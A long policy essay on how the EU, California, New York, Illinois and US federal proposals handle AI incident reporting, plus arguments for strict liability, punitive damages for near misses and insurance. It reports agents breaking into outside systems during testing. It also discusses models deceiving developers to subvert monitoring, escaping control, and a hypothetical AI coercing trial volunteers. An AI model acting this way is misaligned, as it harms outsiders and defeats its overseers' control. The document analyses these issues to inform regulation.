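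The first enforcement test followed incidents in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. OpenAI had notified the EU authorities, and both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office's requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

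Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Both companies may have a legal defence. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". That exemption fits poorly with a model that a company means to sell, but the Act also excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think that these exemptions mean the Act does not apply to the summer's incidents. People familiar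 with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Product-safety law has always centred on the moment of sale, but the damage here seems to have come from testing.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, are by contrast mainly about content. A company that finds its service producing illegal content must stop and remove it, correct the model, and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with the service, keep records and report them, and run a channel for complaints. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude purely internal use. A company could therefore have to report a banned political statement that hurt nobody, but might not have to report a wrong dose that poisoned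 a child, unless some other law applied. For cybersecurity, Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a significant incident, compared with the Code's five days.

### Indirect harm and outside investigators

Companies complain that they cannot tell what they have to report. DLA Piper (2025) notes broad industry criticism of the Act's definition of a serious incident, which contains many undefined or vague terms. One example is "indirectly leads to". A company could spend a lot of effort investigating remote connections between its AI and an incident, and the authority could receive reports with little information about the AI.

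Removing the word "indirectly" would be worse. In the hospital example, the doctor prescribed the drug, and the tool only gave advice. Most AI systems in medicine, recruitment or credit also advise a person who makes the final decision, so a rule limited to direct harm would miss most of the harm they cause. Medical-device law uses the same phrase, and manufacturers have worked with it for years.

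But with a medical device, there are usually only a few steps between the fault and the injury. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about chest pain, is reassured by the answer, and dies at home two days later. Whether the model indirectly led to her death depends on what she would otherwise have done, which the developer cannot know. One developer might report the death and a less cautious one might not, and a regulator would have trouble proving the second wrong. The Act helps a little by accepting a reasonable likelihood of a causal link and an incomplete first report. Worked examples from the Commission would help more, but its draft guidance (European Commission, 2025) does not cover Article 55 reports, so even a final version would do little for developers of general-purpose models.

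The other objection is that companies investigate themselves. Article 73 leaves the inquiry to the provider, in cooperation with the authorities, and GovAI makes the same objection in its brief to the rules for frontier developers. But product safety ordinarily works this way. Device makers also investigate their own incidents, under an authority's supervision, because they have the records and the engineers. The EU can go further, since the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, and the Omnibus lets the AI Office bring in outside experts and auditors for the systems it supervises.

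All of these powers are discretionary. For most civil aircraft, by contrast, EU law requires an independent authority to investigate every accident or serious incident. The case for automatic inquiries is stronger with frontier models than with infusion pumps, because a hospital can test a suspect pump itself, while the developer usually keeps the logs and weights that might explain an AI agent's behaviour. If Euronews is right that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, the Commission has already met this problem in its first case. An automatic inquiry would also need investigators who are able to interpret that evidence and independent enough to publish what they find, and the AI Act does not set up such a body.

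## The case for disclosure backed by government checks: US state and federal rules

California, New York and Illinois give developers much more freedom than the EU does. Their laws require large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules, and to report a few kinds of severe incident to the state. Supporters call this "trust but verify".

*Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, addresses what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that a legislature acting now may entrench rules that do not work, but one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The report proposes using the law to gather evidence. Frontier companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions and requires them to disclose the evidence supporting those precautions.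 Officials then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use the findings to write the next law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* likewise describes the California law as a way to build the evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development.

Shavell used a similar point about knowledge to support liability, whereas "trust but verify" lets the state act before anyone is hurt. Suppose a developer promises in its published rules to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons before its staff use the model widely, but skips the test to keep up with a rival. If nobody is harmed, no victim could sue, but California's attorney general could seek a penalty because the developer broke its own rules.

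### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a working group whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators narrowed the new bill to meet its opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while several business and technology associations opposed it or asked for further changes. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026.

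California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. These "frontier developers" must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. The law places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

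A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it identifies dangerous abilities, decides on safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects its models' weights from theft and responds to incidents. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. The law therefore covers unreleased models, which EU law may not cover.

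SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This protection matters to the "verify" half of the argument because an engineer who saw the company skip a test may be the only person able to contradict its published account. However, the protection covers few people, and legislators removed contractors from it before the bill passed.

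### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, in a way "that results in death or bodily injury".
2. There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
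4. The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and also "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evade the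 control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The statute's wording on harm from a catastrophic risk is ambiguous. Suppose a model acting alone shuts down one hospital's network, causing $20 million in damage, and the same attack could have spread to hundreds of hospitals. On a narrow reading, the risk "materializes" only when the damage passes $1 billion or the casualties pass 50, so the developer has nothing to report. On a wider reading, the developer must report the attack because the harm came from a risk of that size, even though the actual damage was smaller. The statute defines catastrophic risk by what could foreseeably happen, which somewhat supports the wider reading, but a developer's lawyers could reasonably argue for the narrow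 one. The statute also does not define "loss of control".

Neither medical example would fit easily into this list. The model that gave the mother the wrong dose did not escape anyone's control, deceive its developer or threaten mass casualties. Small harms also cannot be added together, because the deaths or damage must come from a single incident. A fault that poisoned one child in each of 60 towns would therefore probably fall outside the definition.

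### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with that of California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a version that takes much of its wording from SB 53. She signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amended one in March 2026. Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315.

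The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and finds that they all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table draws on the text of SB 53, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
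|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who must report incidents | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Who has the heavier duties | Those with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Critical safety incident | The four kinds listed above | Same four | Same four |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
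| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Secrecy of reports | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt | Exempt |
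| First yearly public summary | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, for large developers |

The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer's logs give it good reason to believe that a model has deceived its monitors in a reportable way, and its engineers confirm this on 22 March. In New York and Illinois, the report is due on 4 March. In California, the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only on 22 March and has until 6 April. The earlier start prevents a company from gaining time by investigating slowly, but it also leads to some reports that turn out to be false alarms.

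A developer sends a 24-hour warning to an authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police. In New York, the developer must also file the ordinary report within 72 hours, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 requires the audits that California had dropped. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to do so. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has followed its framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

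This audit is the strongest check in the three laws, but the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the copy of the report it must give the state may also have redactions. The audit covers the part of the act on frameworks and model reports, not the part on incident reporting. An auditor will examine how the company finds and handles incidents only because the framework has to describe this. A company that followed a weak procedure exactly could pass the audit.

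### How much the state can check

"Trust but verify" as enacted is weakest in what officials can do with a report. Under California's SB 53, a report contains the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. If the developer learns more, it may amend the report but does not have to. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, requires a final report with the likely root cause. SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports, but does not itself empower the office to inspect a company, demand its logs or order a repair. The attorney general can sue if a company misses a deadline, makes a materially false statement or breaks its own framework.

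New York may be able to require more disclosure without another statute. Wiley notes that the new office can make regulations, including rules on what a developer must submit after a critical safety incident. The office could require logs and a root-cause analysis. Large developers must pay for the office's work, so it need not rely on general state funds. Illinois also charges them for the cost of administering its law. Both states may still struggle to hire people who understand the evidence, given what AI companies pay.

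The framework duty also has a gap. A large developer can reduce the commitments it is held to by rewriting its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Supporters would answer that customers, journalists and legislators can see when a company weakens its commitments and put pressure on it, which they couldn't do if the policy were secret. That is plausible when several companies publish comparable documents, but less so when competition pushes them all to weaken their commitments.

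The fines are small. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined $1 million for a violation in California (0.002 per cent of its revenue) and $1.5 billion in the EU (3 per cent). Each violation would bring a separate fine, and bad publicity may cost the company more than any of them. The three laws also impose these penalties only on large developers. A company with revenue of $400 million that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report an incident, but faces no fine under these provisions if it fails to.

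Singer and colleagues say that how California sorts incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how it manages AI risk for years. They also recommend that the state ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. SB 53 does part of the sorting by requiring the Office of Emergency Services to review every developer's report but letting it choose whether to review those from the public. Because the reporting threshold is so high, developers will probably send few reports, and the office's staff may spend more of their time on the public's. They will need a quick way to tell a credible warning, such as one from a hospital engineer, from a complaint about a chatbot's rudeness. The advice in *Trust but Verify* has a good chance of reaching them because one of its authors now works at the office. Another author has joined Anthropic.

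None of the three laws requires the state to warn other developers promptly when one reports an incident. NASA, by contrast, sends a prompt warning when a pilot reports a misleading chart. Other companies will learn about incidents mainly from the yearly summary, which must be anonymous and leave out trade secrets. If California received only one report in a year, it could hardly describe the incident usefully without revealing whose model was involved. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would let officials compare incidents across states, but a rival developer whose model had the same flaw would still have to wait for the yearly summary.

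### Federal law

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour, but Merken and Scarcella describe older laws that may apply to an incident. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, and federal laws add similar duties in fields such as health care and finance. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that hides known weaknesses or makes false claims about its safeguards.

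Each of these rules protects a particular group, such as investors or people whose data has leaked. If a model escaped its test environment and explored another company's network without taking personal data, the developer might not have to report it under any of them. If the developer had told the public that its models could not leave the test environment, the Federal Trade Commission might have a case over that false statement, but not over the escape itself.

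Several bills are before Congress. Merken and Scarcella describe one that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, including attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". The bill would come much closer than the state laws to the near-miss reporting that aviation relies on. Another proposal, in the Senate, would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies are taking precautions under a "duty of care".

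The main dispute is over what would happen to the state laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute analysis of Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework, argues that a federal law must replace state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls a different bill, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state AI laws.

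Complying with separate state rules on incident reporting is so far a modest burden. The three states use the same four-part definition, and a company that reports within 72 hours meets every ordinary deadline. It would have to send the report to four offices, because Illinois requires copies to two. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks and also cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The burden would grow if other states chose different definitions.

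The three laws also allow for a federal system. If federal reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to a state's own, California and New York may designate them, and Illinois must. A developer that follows the designated rules then complies with the state's. New York would still receive a copy of each report, but California might not. Illinois will accept a federal system only if it includes independent audits. Congress could therefore create a single reporting channel without overriding the states, provided its standard was no weaker than theirs.

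### Do the thresholds reach only disasters?

The laws require a report when even one person is injured, if the injury results from stolen weights or a loss of control, and the deception category requires no injury at all. Critics are therefore slightly unfair when they object that a developer has to report only when it is too late. Something like the deception category would be a natural starting point for a rule meant to catch early signs that a model is working against its developer.

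But SB 53 requires developers to report a model's deception only if the model deceives its own developer and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that openly ignores an instruction does not qualify, and neither does one that deceives only a customer. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk is materially higher. Developers do not have to report other near misses. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft, whereas the EU's Code gives signatories five days to do so. The theft could still lead to an injury a year later, in another country, with no visible link between the two.

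These limits came from political bargaining. The Assembly committee's list of changes that answered opponents' concerns includes narrowing some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". New York's bill went through a similar change. An earlier New York State Senate draft required developers to report any of four kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt: theft or escape of the weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, unauthorised use of the model, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. The draft also covered smaller models that a company had trained on a frontier model's outputs, a technique called distillation, which the final law does not mention.

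Supporters can fairly reply that a narrow law was better than another veto. The high threshold also spares a small office from handling many trivial reports, and officials have other sources, such as the quarterly summaries and employees' disclosures. But the summaries contain the company's own assessments of what might happen, which reports of actual incidents can show to be wrong. A system meant to produce evidence for the next law must also cover events common enough to learn from, and catastrophes are hopefully too rare for that. California officials considered the Hugging Face break-in to be below their threshold, which suggests that this is already a practical problem.

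The remedy is compatible with "trust but verify". Companies could keep writing their own frameworks while the states adopted a definition like New York's earlier one. The states could perhaps begin with stolen weights and failed controls, which are easier to identify than a model "acting on its own". Developers would still have to judge what counts as evidence of increased risk, so officials would need the power to request the records behind that judgement.

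Newsom has already proposed going beyond disclosure. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that his November 2026 plan would set baseline safety standards, require third-party oversight and give the state emergency power to shut down AI systems. That power would be of little use if officials heard about an emergency 15 days later. SB 53's review process will not necessarily fix this. The Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions of "frontier" models and developers by 1 January 2027, and *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) also calls for legislators to keep those definitions up to date. But the department's mandate does not cover the definition of an incident.

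## The case for making developers pay even when they were careful

A developer in California can fully follow its published framework, report every incident on time, and still owe nothing to the people its model has hurt. Under strict liability, it would pay for the harm however careful it had been. Supporters compare frontier AI with blasting. A demolition company that has followed every safety rule still pays when its rubble hits a passer-by, because the company, not the passer-by, chose to use dynamite.

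In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues, as Shavell did, that developers should choose the precautions and pay for the harm because they understand their systems best. A developer that pays only when it falls short of best practice has little reason to exceed it, and in a field this young, best practice may not be good enough. Suppose OpenAI does all the standard safety training and testing, and someone gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. Weil expects OpenAI would escape liability for negligence, probably even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

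### How much risk to run

A developer also decides how many models to release, how soon, and how many agents to run at once. Economists call this the level of activity, and Shavell argues that strict liability controls it better than negligence does.

Suppose a developer has taken every precaution a court would ask for, and its new model still has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million. If the developer expects to make $60 million from the model, it would release it under a negligence rule, because a careful developer does not have to pay for the harm. Under strict liability it would expect to lose $40 million, so it would wait until the model was safer or more valuable.

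Courts applying negligence seldom ask whether an activity was worth doing. When a driver runs someone over in a large SUV, Weil points out, the court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. In a 2026 manuscript quoted by Ramakrishnan, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, Weil goes further, arguing that some AI failures come from behaviour that nobody can yet predict or prevent, so a court cannot name any precaution the developer should have taken.

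Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself as the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or ought to know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and he thinks a company that tried this would risk punitive damages.

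That is a good answer to the claim that negligence law cannot cover such failures. But a drug too harmful for anyone is an extreme case. A jury would find it much harder to decide that a company should have released three models in a year instead of four. Under strict liability, the company would make that calculation itself.

### What victims can prove

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which summarises a model bill, calls proof of negligence an "impossible burden" when the important choices about design, training and safety are hidden inside a few companies. To prove negligence in the pharmacy example, the boy's family would have to find out what dosage tests the developer ran, what they showed, and what better tests would have cost. Under strict liability, the family would only have to show that the model's answer caused the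 poisoning.

It is sometimes possible to prove that a developer was at fault. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, who says courts do not always need to look inside the system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. A model that fails to convert pounds to kilograms looks like a similar case.

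Fault is harder to infer when no single answer looks wrong, as when a model helps an attacker through a long series of requests that each seem harmless. Under strict liability, victims of the attack would not have to prove that the developer was at fault. They would still have to prove that the developer's model made the attack possible, rather than a rival's model or an ordinary search engine, and the developer may hold the only logs that could be used as evidence.

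Nobody has yet settled what a careful AI developer does. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, to whom *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds, considers it premature to rely on existing tort law while the norms of AI are so new. But this is mainly a problem for negligence, because a court applying strict liability does not need to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

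American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities without needing a statute. They developed this doctrine from an English case of 1868, *Rylands v Fletcher*, in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbouring coal mine. The mill owner had to pay although he had not been careless himself. A related rule covers people who keep wild animals such as tigers.

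Courts often take their test from one of two Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Second Restatement lists six factors for a court to weigh:

1. How likely the activity is to cause harm.
2. How serious the harm would be.
3. Whether reasonable care can remove the risk.
4. How common the activity is.
5. Whether it suits the place where it happens.
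6. Whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The Third Restatement has only two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be "of common usage".

Training and deploying a frontier model takes so much computing power that Weil considers the activity clearly uncommon. He expects more dispute over whether the risk stays high when developers are careful. On that question he can cite a 2023 statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was about AI in general, so it would not prove that any particular model was dangerous, but a company whose chief executive had signed it could hardly dismiss the risk as far-fetched.

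The requirement that the activity be uncommon may be harder to meet than Weil allows. The Third Restatement's commentary treats supplying a town's electricity as common, even if only one company runs the power lines, because the lines reach most buildings. A court could reason the same way about a model that millions of people use every day. Ramakrishnan adds that as more companies build models with dangerous abilities, the activity will become harder to call abnormal.

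He also notes that courts generally apply the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. A quarry that sets off dynamite is strictly liable, but the dynamite's seller usually is not. A developer that sells access to its model looks more like the seller. But when a company runs its own agents, as OpenAI did in the break-in at Hugging Face, it is the user, so this objection largely does not apply. Even then, the doctrine covers only physical harm to people and property, which may not include stolen data.

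Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. Most judges will probably see it that way, so strict liability for developers would almost certainly need a statute.

### The model bill and the drafts in Congress

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published its model bill in July 2026. The bill would treat frontier development as an ultra-hazardous activity, but only when a model causes catastrophic harm, defined as any of these:

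- the death of at least 100 people
- serious injury to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

The totals can come from one event or from any 12-month period, whereas California's SB 53 counts only casualties from a single incident. A dosage fault that seriously injured 500 children in 500 towns within a year would therefore meet the Institute's threshold. Victims of harm below that threshold would have to rely on existing law. The mother in the pharmacy example would gain nothing from the bill unless the same model had injured hundreds of other people, and she might have no way to find that out.

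Only companies that train or control the most powerful general-purpose models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, would be strictly liable. The bill exempts deployers, universities and users. If several frontier developers contributed to the harm, a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company would recover the others' shares from them. No developer could defend itself by arguing that its model had acted on its own.

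Under the bill, a developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any version of the model. Because the harm must be foreseeable, the parties would still argue to some extent about what the developer should have known. The bill would also void contracts that make customers cover a developer's damages, ban forced arbitration, and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury. State attorneys general could seek civil penalties.

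The drafts in Congress are less clearly strict. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act in November 2026. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions civil penalties but sets out no rules on compensation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That wording leaves open whether liability would be strict. A careful developer's model can also do things that nobody intended, but "unintended" describes the model's action and not the developer's care, so a court could still require proof of carelessness unless the final text says that fault is irrelevant.

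Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers for harm that the developers' agents cause, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. That description alone doesn't establish that the bill imposes strict liability, because a law can make suing easier without abolishing fault, for example by requiring the developer to prove that it was careful.

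A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Roll Call reported in *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) that Hawley's call for new rules put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party.

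The White House also favours liability, but prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt existing American law covers rogue agents. If Calo is right about the courts, most victims would have to prove negligence under the White House's approach.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Strict liability can be very weak when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. If a company worth $50 billion runs a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can pay at most $50 billion, so its expected payment is at most $0.5 billion, a twentieth of the expected harm. It has no financial reason to spend more than $0.5 billion on prevention.

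The company also has no reason to care how far the harm exceeds its assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in one of two ways. Both carry a 1 per cent chance of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. If the more dangerous release is also more profitable, a strictly liable developer will choose it, because either disaster would bankrupt the developer.

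He argues that negligence works better here, since a developer that takes enough care owes nothing. In another of his examples, a developer with assets of $5 billion has a 2 per cent chance of causing $200 billion in harm and can choose one of three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Developer's total expected cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence if a court accepts the programme as due care |
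|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million | $10 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million | $200 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, because it prevents $1.8 billion more in expected harm than the basic one and costs only $190 million more. A strictly liable developer will still choose the basic programme, because it costs the developer least. Under negligence, if courts require the advanced programme, the developer will buy it for $50 million, because with the basic one it would be found careless and face an expected cost of $60 million.

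Ramakrishnan is right that negligence does better here, but only up to a point. If courts require the comprehensive programme, the developer can spend $200 million and be safe from lawsuits, or it can buy the basic programme and risk bankruptcy, at an expected cost of $60 million. On these figures, it will choose the basic programme. A developer that can lose only a small part of what it puts at risk will take too little care under either rule.

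### Charging for catastrophes that nearly happened

Weil proposes making developers pay for the largest risks while they still can. When a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would award punitive damages on top of the victims' compensation to reflect that risk.

He gives the example of an AI system that a drug company uses to run a clinical trial. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted it to do this. The case reveals that the developer released a system that will deceive and coerce people to reach a goal, and compensation for the participants' injuries may be small compared with that danger. A more capable system with the same tendency might have hidden the tendency until it could do far more damage.

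If a catastrophe would cost *H* and *n* of these "warning shots" occur for each catastrophe, punitive damages of *H/n* per warning shot make the developer's expected payments equal the expected harm. This works only if the company and its insurers can pay *H/n*. If they can pay at most *M*, the method covers catastrophes costing up to *n × M*. According to Weil, with 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with only ten they are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks.

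The following sums are for the company worth $50 billion with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and they exclude ordinary compensation.

| Warning shots per catastrophe | Expected number of warning shots | Punitive damages needed for each | Could the company pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | $100 billion | Only half |
| 20 | 0.2 | $50 billion | Just |
| 100 | 1 | $10 billion | Yes |
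| 1,000 | 10 | $1 billion | Yes |

Even in the first row, the company's expected payment is $5 billion, ten times what it would be if it paid only after a catastrophe, so imperfect punitive damages could still do a lot of good.

Estimating the risk is the harder problem. Suppose one expert witness puts the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe at 1 per cent and another puts it at one in a million. The expected harm is $10 billion on the first estimate and $1 million on the second, and the jury has no record of past catastrophes to help it decide which is closer. Weil accepts that courts would need better methods and wants technical researchers to develop them. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) compares his proposal with a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the expected harm an activity does to others. Such a tax would not depend on warning shots, but officials would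 have to estimate the risk from every model, not just those that had already caused harm.

American constitutional law also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the trial participants were due $20 million, a punitive award of $10 billion would be 500 times as much. The Court also ruled in 2007 that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. A legislature might avoid some of these limits by making the extra payment a civil penalty owed to the state.

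Weil concedes that the method fails if warning shots are rare, as they would be if dangerous models learned to hide their intentions. In that case, he says, governments may need to approve models before release, as regulators do with drugs. Large awards for near misses would also give developers a strong reason to keep quiet about them.

### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Compulsory insurance would increase how much a company could pay. If the company worth $50 billion also had to carry $50 billion of cover, Weil's method would require 10 warning shots for each trillion-dollar catastrophe instead of 20. An insurer would also have its own money at stake, giving it a reason to examine the developer's precautions before release and charge more if they were poor. But regulators would have to estimate the most harm a model was likely to cause, and insurers would need similar estimates to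 set their premiums. Weil says this will probably require better ways of testing models.

Insurers already disagree about whether to cover much smaller AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Some underwriters at Lloyd's of London have offered cover since 2025 for losses when a company's AI tools fail. A business that uses a chatbot may be able to buy such a policy, but it is designed for ordinary commercial losses, not the catastrophes that worry Weil.

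Nuclear power offers a precedent for insuring against a rare disaster. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American reactor must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. For the most serious accidents, operators must also give up the defence that they were careful. Operators are not liable for damage beyond the $16 billion, and Congress decides whether to provide more money.

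Weil thinks a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. In the trillion-dollar example, a cap of $16 billion would cut the company's expected payment from $0.5 billion to $0.16 billion. He adds that regulators know how to keep a nuclear plant safe, but that nobody can yet write rules that would guarantee frontier AI is safe.

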